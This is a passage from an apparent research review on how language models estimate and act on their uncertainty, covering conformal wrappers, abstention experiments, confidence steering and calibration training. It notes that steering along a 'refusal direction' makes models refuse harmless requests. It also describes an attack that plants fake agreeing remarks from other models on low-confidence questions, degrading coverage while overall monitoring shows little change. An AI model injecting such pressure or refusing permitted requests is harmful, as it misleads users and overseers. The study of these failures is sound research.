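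When the wrapper works from sampled answers, it can only list answers the model produces. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes methods that need no token probabilities and score each sampled answer by how close it is in meaning to the others. But no threshold can raise coverage above 80% if the model never produces a correct answer to 20% of the questions, however many times it is sampled. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied would cause this problem.

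In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to delete false claims from long answers. Their models wrote about eight subjects, including inventions, films and landmarks. The researchers split each answer into separate claims, had GPT-4o label each claim true or false, and computed an uncertainty score for each from the writing model's token probabilities. For each calibration answer, they found the lowest uncertainty score of any false claim. Deleting every claim with at least that score would leave only true ones. They used these scores to choose one threshold meant to leave no false claims in 80% of new answers.

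For Gemma-3-12B, this worked on average but not for each subject. Answers about films were free of false claims 87.7% of the time, but answers about artworks only 65.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a small network to predict a suitable threshold for each prompt, which brought the two figures to 80.0% and 81.2%. Across all eight subjects, the average distance from the target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9.

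The improvement doesn't show that Gemma knew it was weaker on artworks. The small network's only input was an embedding of the prompt from a separate model, so it had no access to Gemma's hidden states. Like other learned calibrators, it depended on graded answers.

With either kind of threshold, the wrapper also deleted about four-fifths of the true claims to meet the guarantee. For Mistral 7B, fewer than four claims per answer survived on average. The uncertainty scores were not very good at picking out false claims. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the best of them reached 0.36 for Mistral, and random scores reached 0.19. A wrapper can make up for a weak score by deleting more claims, and even an empty answer meets the requirement because it contains no false claims.

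### When other models agree on a wrong answer

Exchangeability can fail even when the kinds of question stay the same. Hu and Su tuned a wrapper on four open models that answered science and TruthfulQA questions with no remarks from other models in the prompt. They then followed the same kinds of question with six invented remarks from other "models", such as "I think this answer is (B)". When all six supported the same wrong option, coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. When they supported the correct option or were mixed, coverage rose to about 94%.

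Part of the drop came from using one threshold for all four models, but giving each model its own didn't solve the problem. Coverage was then 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74% for Mistral-7B and 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The loss was smaller with a 95% target. At 99% it disappeared, because the sets then contained nearly every option.

An attacker can hide the failure by choosing which questions to target. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities into a single system and applied the false remarks only to the tenth of questions on which the system was least confident. The attacker didn't need to know the answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, but overall coverage fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%, so someone monitoring only overall coverage would notice little.

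Hu and Su also tested a rule that Wang and colleagues had proposed for debates between models. The system acts on its answer if the set contains one option and otherwise asks a person. In the original work, the rule intercepted 81.9% of the cases in which the models agreed on a wrong answer. Hu and Su applied it to questions where the false remarks had changed the system's top answer from right to wrong. The averaged system acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of these cases, and Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, did so in 71.4%.

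A standard fix for changed conditions is to give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. It has no effect here because the questions haven't changed. Tuning the wrapper on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but it requires knowing in advance which questions an attacker will choose. It also raised the average set size from 2.4 options to 3.1. The system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% for the original system without pressure.

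The models' probabilities could still have been their own uncertainty, despite these results. A student who hears six classmates choose C may reasonably become less sure of B, and a model with credences might do the same. The new probabilities simply no longer matched a threshold based on the old ones. But the results do show that a valid guarantee can hide large differences in how firmly models hold their answers. When answering alone, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave the correct option almost the same average probability, about 0.76 and 0.75, and each could have had a valid 90% guarantee. Under pressure, that probability fell by 0.75 for Qwen and by 0.15 for Gemma.

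### Who decides to abstain?

Developers often use conformal methods to decide when a system should not answer. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, uses one threshold to decide whether to answer and another to choose which sampled responses to show. *I-CALM* (2026) distinguishes such wrappers, which leave the model unchanged, from training a model to abstain.

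When the app withholds an answer because the set contains three options, the wrapper is enforcing a limit. The model's output would be the same without the wrapper. If the developers raise the permitted error rate from 10% to 20%, the app will list fewer options and may answer questions it used to withhold, although the model is no more certain than before. They could also take the scores from another source. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator can supply them, and the app would then abstain on different questions although the model had not changed.

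The model's uncertainty may still contribute to the decision. Suppose a supervisor notices that a pharmacist hesitates before giving wrong answers, and takes over whenever the pharmacist hesitates. The supervisor makes the decision to stop, but bases it on the pharmacist's doubt. A wrapper that uses the model's probabilities could work the same way if those probabilities reflect doubt. If it used random scores instead, it would be like a supervisor who takes over at random. The app would then look extremely cautious without any doubt behind its caution. It would list a single option for fewer than one question in 200, and that option would be right a quarter of the time.

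A coverage guarantee doesn't ensure that the app's answers are reliable when it answers only some questions. Suppose that, on 100 questions with four options each, the app lists one option for 40 and all four for the other 60. If the single options are right 30 times, the sets contain the correct answer 90 times out of 100. But if the app answers only when it has a single option, its answers are right 75% of the time. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by tuning a threshold for the error rate among accepted answers, and it doesn't claim a conformal guarantee for the result.

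Vishwakarma and colleagues passed the wrapper's output back to the model by removing the options outside the set and asking the question again. When Llama-3 had to choose among 15 software tools, this raised its accuracy from 81.4% to 87.9%. On MMLU with four options, its accuracy barely changed. Here the wrapper affects the model's answers by giving it an easier question. The model gets no sign that options were removed or that its first answer was doubtful, so it can answer more accurately without becoming more aware of what it doesn't know.

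## Do language models form and use their own estimate of uncertainty?

A conformal wrapper withholds answers according to a threshold that developers set. A model without a wrapper can also write "I don't know" or look something up instead of answering directly. If the model's own doubt leads it to do this, the doubt meets a condition that many philosophers place on representations, which is that the system must use them. Researchers can test this by altering the state they take to be the model's confidence. If the model's behaviour then changes in the way a change in confidence should produce, the uncertainty is the model's own.

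Suppose researchers take the model in the student's app and lower its confidence from 0.95 to 0.62 without giving it new facts about the drug. If it has to answer, it should still choose B, which remains the most likely option. If it can look the drug up, and a lookup loses one point and a wrong answer loses ten, as before, it should now check. If a wrong answer loses only two points, checking is worthwhile only when confidence is below 50%, so the model should still answer without checking. A state that made the model check in both cases would look more like general caution than like confidence.

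### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

A model that writes "almost certain" might work out its confidence when asked, or retrieve an estimate it has already formed. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Its ratings were fairly informative, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

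The method relies on the fact that a token's hidden state in such models can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In this prompt, a line break came between the answer and the request for a rating, so the state at the line break can't depend on the request. If that state helps to determine the rating, the model must have begun to evaluate the answer before it processed the request.

The researchers first steered the model along a direction that separates high-confidence questions from low-confidence ones. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the ratings, most strongly in layers 21–25 of the model's 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating, worked best in layers 30–35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

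They then took questions with high confidence ratings and replaced the model's representation of each answer with an average over other answers, so that the model could no longer evaluate it. The ratings fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original state in a single layer, only at the line break, brought back part of the lost confidence.

In another experiment, researchers moved the line-break state from one question to another. A state from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence question, even though the text of each question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence didn't have this effect, so the state must carry more than the content of a particular answer.

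Finally, they cut connections between tokens. With a short prompt, cutting the last token's connection to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Cutting its direct connections to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore seems to retrieve an earlier estimate rather than judge the answer again. With the longer ten-level prompt, however, cutting the connection to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the estimate also reached the end of the prompt through the many tokens in between.

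The estimate reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities combined explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and the line-break state explained a further 38%. Steering the state that produces the answer's first token left the ratings unchanged. A fixed habit of phrasing wouldn't produce these results, though the line-break state could still reflect how sure people usually sound about questions of that kind. The main findings also held for a small Qwen model, for mathematics and MMLU questions, and largely for the reasoning model Magistral Small.

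The prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before. The experiments therefore show that an estimate forms before the model is asked for a rating, but not that one forms whenever it answers a question. The ratings were also the only behaviour the researchers measured, and a model could retrieve an estimate to report it without ever using it for anything else.

### From confidence to abstention

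In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues studied a higher-stakes decision, whether to answer at all. All four phases of the study used the same 1,000 factual questions, each with four options.

In phase 1, the models had to answer every question. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 63.7% of the questions right, but its token probabilities were far too high. The researchers fitted a temperature of 4.1 on a separate set of questions and used the scaled probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They measured this confidence before the model could decline to answer, so they could use it to predict what the model would do later.

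Phase 2 added a fifth option, which was to decline to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. It declined more often when its phase 1 confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant text, or any one feature of the question's wording.

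On the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of 77%, which the researchers call its implicit threshold. The shift from declining to answering was gradual, and confidence alone left much of the model's behaviour unexplained. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 means no better than knowing the overall rate of abstention and 1 means perfect prediction. The 77% is also a confidence after temperature scaling. Before scaling, it corresponds to a raw probability between 99.3% and 99.98%, depending on how the rest of the probability is spread over the other options.

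Phase 3 used activation steering, which requires access to a model's hidden states, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B. They built a vector from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model answered 500 other questions. Gemma declined about 28% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

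In phase 4, the models were told to estimate their chance of being right without writing it down, and to decline to answer if that estimate was below a given threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose and as its phase 1 confidence fell, and the two effects were similar in size.

| Model | Fitted temperature | Questions declined in phase 2 | Implicit threshold in phase 2 | Instructed threshold at which a model with 80% confidence declines half the time |
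|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.1 | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 29.3 | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 4.9 | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

The models followed the instruction only roughly. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, even a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the instruction would have declined none. Gemma barely responded to the original prompt. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one with which Gemma declined every question at a threshold of 100%.

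They also collected stated confidence in a separate step after phase 1. It was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63–0.75 for the scaled probabilities. Yet adding it to the scaled probabilities improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. For GPT-4o, with the same control variables in each case, the pseudo-R² was 0.148 with stated confidence, 0.153 with scaled probability, and 0.215 with both. GPT-4o's stated confidence therefore predicted its abstentions fairly well, even though it was almost useless for finding its errors. One would expect this pattern if the model had its own estimate of uncertainty but that estimate was inaccurate.

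### Why scaled probabilities predict abstention better

Raw token probabilities predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much less well than scaled ones. The control variables alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.044. Adding raw probabilities raised it to 0.063, while adding scaled ones raised it to 0.153. The other three models showed the same pattern. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues suggest that calibration decodes the model's hidden confidence better. If they are right, the app's 62% might be closer to the model's own uncertainty than the raw 95%.

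A simpler explanation is that temperature scaling spreads out the confidence values in a way that suits the regression. The regression assumes that each extra percentage point of confidence changes the log-odds of abstaining by the same amount, but an overconfident model's raw probabilities cluster near 100%. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives its chosen option 0.6 on one question, 0.99 on another and 0.9999 on a third. A temperature of 4.1 turns these into 0.52, 0.75 and 0.90. The raw values 0.99 and 0.9999 are so close that the regression has to predict almost the same rate of abstention for both, while the scaled values are far enough apart for it to predict different rates. If the model abstains more often on the second question than on the third, the scaled values will predict its behaviour better, even if nothing in the network corresponds to 0.75 or 0.90.

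The researchers report that the advantage remained after they standardised both predictors. But standardising only shifts and rescales the values, so those that were crowded together stay crowded relative to the rest. A fairer comparison would use the log-odds of the raw probabilities, or only their ranks, which temperature scaling usually changes very little.

The result shows that the model's choices reflect differences between token probabilities that look negligible on the raw scale, but not which scale, if any, the model uses. Phase 4 is more informative because it compares confidence with thresholds stated as percentages. If scaled probability were the model's credence and the model followed the instruction, at 80% confidence it would switch from answering to declining at a threshold of 80%. DeepSeek came close, at 76%, though its switch was the most gradual of the four models. GPT-4o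 switched at 46%, so either its credences differ from its scaled probabilities or it does not apply the threshold properly.

### Confidence or a tendency to abstain?

The steering experiment offers the most direct evidence that a model uses its confidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the vector changed. The researchers built the vector from questions ranked by "confidence margin", the scaled probability of the best real option minus that of the option to decline. These probabilities averaged 0.64 and 0.12 for the 25 high-margin questions, and 0.29 and 0.27 for the 25 low-margin ones. The vector therefore separates questions on which Gemma was fairly sure from questions on which it was close to declining. Subtracting it might lower the model's confidence, or it might make the model more likely to decline without changing its confidence.

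The researchers tried to settle this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. They measured the shift in confidence as the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the probability of declining (option 5). But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it declined exactly when option 5 was more probable than each of the other four. The measure is therefore a change in the same margin that determines whether Gemma declines.

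Without steering, the best real option had an average probability of 0.37 and option 5 had 0.25. If a vector only raises option 5's probability to 0.40, the other probabilities must shrink by a fifth to keep the total at 1, and the best real option falls to 0.30. Its margin over option 5 goes from +0.12 to −0.10, so the model declines, and the analysis counts this as a large shift in confidence. But the best option still has 49% of the probability given to the four real options. Measuring that share would have avoided the problem, and the researchers did measure it when they compared the models' probabilities between phases 1 and 2.

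The researchers' own argument about phase 4 supports the same conclusion. They found that probabilities measured after the threshold instruction mostly reflected the decision to abstain rather than the belief behind it, so they called these probabilities "post-decisional" and relied on the ones from phase 1. The same doubt applies to the steering vector and the mediator, because both use probabilities from prompts that offered the option to decline. The researchers chose these prompts because steering vectors usually work best in the context they come from.

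Other work suggests that abstention can have its own directions. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for separate directions for ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge, and requests that conflict with human values. It builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that adding a "refusal direction" makes models refuse even harmless requests. Such steering could make a model refuse without making it less sure of what it knows. Gemma's state just before its answer in phase 1 also predicted which questions it would decline in phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers had accounted for both scaled and stated confidence. They could not identify the additional information in that state, and the steering vector may have acted on it.

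In phase 3 the researchers steered Gemma just before its answer. In the study of how models compute confidence, steering at that position didn't change the confidence they stated. The results don't contradict each other, because one study used multiple-choice questions and the other used open ones. But the state that produced the confidence ratings may not be the one that changed abstention.

A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), avoids part of the problem by asking models for their confidence before mentioning abstention. The models first answered questions and stated their confidence. Later they saw their answers again and decided whether to show each one to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed these later decisions. That direction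 came from the model's state just after it answered, before it had the option to abstain, so the direction can't simply encode the probability of choosing option 5.

Kumaran interprets stated confidence as "commit-readiness", a disposition to stand behind an answer, rather than as an estimate of being right. Across four non-reasoning models and two sets of questions, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. The median difference was only 0.02 for scaled token probabilities.

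Badly informed confidence could also produce a difference of this kind. A student who wrongly thinks she knows a lot about opera will answer the opera questions and skip others. Her confidence will predict which questions she answers much better than it predicts which ones she gets right, but it is still her confidence. Kumaran tests this possibility by removing from stated confidence whatever it shares with scaled token probabilities. What remained still predicted the decision, but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This makes a separate readiness to commit more likely, but it doesn't rule out mistaken confidence, which would also predict the student's choices and not her results. The two should respond differently to the penalty for wrong answers, because even a badly informed student should skip more questions when that penalty is higher.

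### When the penalty for errors rises

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested how models respond to penalties for wrong answers. They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, that a correct answer would earn one point, "ABSTAIN" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose λ points, with λ between 0.1 and 100. The questions came from *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The models also stated their confidence.

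With confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ. This is positive only if

c > λ / (1 + λ)

so a model should answer above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 91% when it is 10, and above 99% when it is 100. The researchers never told the models these thresholds.

The models kept answering almost everything, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is reasonable, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence at penalties of 10 or more was 67%. At that confidence, answering with a penalty of 10 has an expected score of 0.67 − 3.3, or about −2.6 points. Only 26% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Instructing the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference for any of them.

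The researchers then applied the rule themselves, accepting an answer only when the stated confidence was above the threshold. To compare different penalties, they divided each score by 1 + λ. At penalties of 10 or more, applying the rule raised GPT-5-mini's average on *Humanity's Last Exam* from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to nearly zero. The researchers conclude that the models' confidence contains useful information that the models don't use.

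The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which is better than any of the ten models scored on that test, even with the rule applied. GPT-5-nano gained the most mainly because its stated confidence was low, about 51% on average, so the rule rejected nearly all its answers. The experiment clearly shows that the models failed to abstain, but it provides less evidence about whether they had a good estimate to act on.

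### How both results can hold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues mostly measured which questions a model declines, while Wang and colleagues measured whether it declines more of them as the penalty rises. A model could use its uncertainty without taking the costs into account, for example by always declining when its confidence is below 30%. It would do well in phase 2, because its abstentions would follow its confidence perfectly, but raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would not change which questions it declines.

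The prompts also encouraged different behavior. In phase 2, the prompt encouraged caution and listed declining as one of five options. In phase 4, it gave the threshold as a percentage and spelled out the steps. Wang and colleagues asked for the model's "best answer" and mentioned abstention only in the scoring rule. Their models had to work out that a penalty of 10 means a threshold of 91%. The two studies also used different measures of confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

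Moon tested some of these differences separately. To follow a threshold, a model has to treat abstention as an available reply, have a usable probability estimate, and compare that estimate with the threshold. In 12 versions of open models with 3–8 billion parameters, at a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase reduced abstention by 5.5 percentage points.

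Moon then ran a test that required no self-knowledge. The prompt showed the model its own answer, gave the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to submit it under a given threshold. On Moon's measure, a model that applied the threshold exactly would score 1 and one that ignored it would score 0. The models averaged 0.037. Because these models failed to apply the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability, their failure to respond to thresholds can't show that they lack an uncertainty of their own.

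The same experiment gives a reason not to read too much into high abstention rates, since one line about the reply format affected them far more than the threshold did. A cautious prompt can make a model decline more questions, but it can't explain why GPT-4o mostly declined the ones on which it had been less confident, because the prompt was the same for every question in phase 2.

Larger models may handle thresholds better. According to Moon, four frontier models in a study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The strongest models Smolin and Wilder tested made fairly consistent decisions about patients and players when the same costs were described in several ways. The models that ignored penalties in Wang and colleagues' tests were mostly small or old, so they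 may have failed partly because they are weak at applying rules.

Psychologists distinguish between monitoring one's own thinking and using that monitoring to control one's behaviour. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can often predict their own performance to some extent but fail to adapt their behaviour accordingly. A model might also understand the penalties but attach no value to the points, in which case it would have no reason to abstain, however unsure it was. Insensitivity to penalties is therefore evidence that models use their uncertainty poorly, but at most weak evidence that they have none.

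### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Steering the model and varying the penalties would be more informative together than separately. Suppose researchers find a vector that they believe lowers a model's confidence in an answer from 80% to 60%. They could apply it under instructions that set different penalties, and compare the results with those of a vector that only makes the model more likely to decline to answer.

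| Instruction | If steering lowers confidence from 80% to 60% | If steering only promotes declining |
|---|---|---|
| Decline if less than 50% sure | The model still answers | It declines more often |
| Decline if less than 70% sure | It switches from answering to declining | It declines more often |
| Decline if *more* than 70% sure | It switches from declining to answering | It declines more often |
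| The prompt gives the answer an 80% chance of being right; decline below 70% | It still answers | It declines more often |

The reversed instruction in the third row is the most useful because the two explanations predict opposite changes. Researchers could give the model a natural reason for it by saying that they are collecting questions it finds hard, so it should skip the ones it is sure about. The last row uses Moon's method. If the prompt supplies the probability, a model that follows the instruction doesn't need to use its own estimate, so lowering that estimate should have little effect.

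The experiment would work only with a model that follows such instructions without steering. Moon's small models would fail in every row, and researchers could learn nothing about their confidence from the failure. Of the four models in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, DeepSeek followed thresholds most closely on average, and researchers can steer it because its weights are public.

The vector should also come from prompts that don't mention abstention, as Kumaran's did. Researchers should measure how it changes each real option's share of the probability, rather than its margin over declining. They could then apply the same vector while the model decides whether to look something up or which bets to accept. If a single drop in confidence, say from 80% to 60%, accounted for the changes in all these decisions, a tendency to abstain could not explain them.

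## If calibration is trained into the weights, does it become the model's own?

Developers can also train the model to state the corrected number itself. The student's app would then need no calibrator, because the model would write "B, 62%" unaided. As with a temperature absorbed into the weights, there would be no separate part left to call external. But the 62% would now be in the model's text, where it can influence what the model writes next, so there is more reason to call it the model's own than there is for a number that appears only on the app's screen.

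### From sampled answers to stated confidence

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, trained two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, to state corrected confidence. Their procedure has four steps, shown here with invented figures for the pharmacology question:

1. They sample 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and count how often each answer occurs. B might occur 95 times and D five times.
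2. With the answer key, they fit an isotonic calibrator that turns these frequencies into probabilities of being correct. It might turn 0.95 into 0.62 and 0.05 into 0.10.
3. They translate each probability into one of five phrases, each covering a fifth of the scale. B gets "high confidence" and D gets "very low confidence".
4. They train the model further on its own answers with these phrases attached. They include at most one wrong answer per question, because training on many wrong answers can make the model less accurate.

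Afterwards the model writes an answer and a phrase in a single response, without repeated sampling.

| Model and test | AUROC, asked without training | AUROC, comparing 20 samples | AUROC, after training | Accuracy, without and with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7%, 60.1% |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3%, 53.2% |
| Ministral, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1%, 71.2% |
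| Llama, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5%, 65.3% |

(SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations.)

When Hager and colleagues left out the calibrator, Llama's AUROC on SocialIQA was only 0.680. The calibrator is an increasing function, which can't improve a ranking, so the low score probably comes from converting the frequencies into just five phrases. If most raw frequencies were close to 1, nearly every answer would have received the same phrase, whereas the corrected frequencies spread over several.

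Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used a similar procedure but had the models state numbers with two decimals. On grade-school mathematics problems, training cut GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. Leaving out the calibrator barely affected the AUROC on any of their three training datasets, but the ECE was 0.23 to 0.40 instead of 0.04 to 0.08. As with temperature scaling, the ranking came from the model (here, from how consistently it answered) and the scale came from an answer key, but here the trained model has to produce both.

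### Stating what a probe finds

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, took the numbers from a probe instead. They trained a linear probe on trivia questions to predict whether Qwen3-14B's final answer would be right, using the model's hidden state just before that answer. They then had the model answer each question 20 times and replaced the confidence in its text with the probe's number. In one response, the model wrongly named York as a European City of Culture and gave a confidence of 85, which they changed to 66. They used a second model to reject responses whose wording did not fit the new number, and trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited responses.

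| Source of the confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, three other factual datasets | AUROC, three other factual datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Isotonic calibrator fitted on trivia | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Training on the share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Training on the probe's numbers | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The external calibrator did best on the kind of question used to fit it, but its error on the other datasets was more than twice that of the model trained on the probe's numbers.

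The third row is puzzling. The share of sampled answers that are right estimates a question's true accuracy better than the probe does, yet the model learned less well from it. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn only what its hidden states encode. Suppose two drug questions produce nearly the same hidden state, but the model gets one right nine times in ten and the other three times in ten. To state 90% for one and 30% for the other, it would have to memorise the questions. The probe gives both about the same number. The model can learn to derive such numbers from its hidden state, including for new questions.

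If this explanation is right, the trained confidence draws on information the model already had, and training teaches the model to connect that information with error. In the earlier rare-drug example, only the probe linked an unusual name to a higher chance of being wrong. A model that has learned to state the probe's number makes that link itself.

The trained model also inherits the probe's failure to detect consistent errors. When the original model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options, every source of confidence stayed high, averaging between 0.65 and 0.89. The trained model's confidences also remained partly incoherent. They totalled more than 200% across mutually exclusive answers on 13.3% of trivia questions, down from 33.3% for the original model.

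### Rewarding accurate or faithful reports

Reinforcement learning needs no target number for each answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) have the model state a confidence c with its answer and subtract a Brier score from the usual reward for being right:

reward = R − (c − R)², where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Like the Brier payments described earlier, this reward is highest on average when c equals p, the answer's chance of being right. The average is then p², so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

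Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that such scoring rules could reveal a model's credences, since a model can't receive the money. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the reward changes the weights whether or not the model values it. But this training strengthens anything that helps predict correctness, so an accurate number afterward doesn't show that the model had that credence before.

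*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule in a different notation. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. But Fan and colleagues found that models trained with such rewards still stated only a handful of confidence values on coding problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training on examples of calibrated confidence cut ECE on unfamiliar tests from 0.469 to 0.255 but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. Starting reinforcement learning from that model improved both measures.

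Other researchers have trained models to express confidence that matches their own behaviour. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to hedge more when their answers vary more. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for faithfulness, meaning how closely their stated confidence matched the agreement between sampled responses. The models also predicted how close this match was, and responses with above-average faithfulness got more weight in training when the prediction was accurate. After training on one dataset, the models were more faithful across ten tasks.

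If a model answers B in 95 of 100 samples, a purely faithful report would be 95% and an accurate one 62%. It is easier to argue that the faithful report comes from the model alone, since no answer key sets its value. (Liu and colleagues add smaller rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence, so their method does use an answer key.) However, sampling frequencies may not measure belief. If they don't, the model has learned to predict its own behaviour and may still not report what it believes.

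### Trained and post-hoc correction compared

Guo and colleagues compared their trained model with the original model corrected by temperature scaling. On five sets of factual questions, a single temperature reduced the ECE from 0.357 to 0.185 and the share of wrong answers with more than 50% confidence from 88.5% to 69.4%. A temperature that varied with the input reduced them to 0.166 and 53.4%, and training reduced them to 0.036 and 3.2%. The comparison gives training an advantage, because temperature scaling works poorly when a model is right on only about a quarter of the questions, as this one was, and because Guo and colleagues didn't include Platt scaling.

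They also found that training changed the model's token probabilities mostly at the digit that states the confidence. In the last layers of the original model, right and wrong answers both led to high digits, but after training many wrong answers led to low ones. They then compared the two models' hidden states at that digit, using a measure that equals 1 when the states for different examples are arranged the same way relative to each other in both models. It stayed close to 1 in every layer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the original model already had a weak confidence-related structure, and that training sharpened the late step that turns it into a number.

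The evidence that training changed the last layers is stronger than the evidence that the model already had an estimate of its confidence. A similarity measure over whole hidden states can miss a small change in one important direction. And if the original states contained only signs of error, such as an unfamiliar name, training could have taught the last layers to combine them, much as a probe does. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma had an estimate before it was asked for one, which makes an existing estimate more plausible here, but they studied a different model.

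In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) compared training against steering and post-hoc calibration. They found directions in the hidden states that separate ambiguous sentences from clarified versions. They either steered the model along these directions or trained it on questions while penalising changes to its hidden states in any other direction. The table gives a smoothed version of ECE for Llama-3.3-70B on open-ended questions, with the probability of the generated answer as the confidence.

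| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Steering | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuning restricted to random directions | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning restricted to ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Fine-tuning of any kind produced most of the improvement, and the ambiguity directions added a little. On multiple-choice questions, post-hoc calibrators also reduced the error substantially without any training, and combining them with fine-tuning often worked better. The models' stated confidence generally improved less than their token probabilities. If the training had given the model a better credence, we would expect the improvement to appear in both.

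### Imitating a calibrated person

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were early to train a model to state calibrated confidence. They also raised the objection that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

Their own experiment supports several replies. They trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with the model's accuracy on that type of question. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208.

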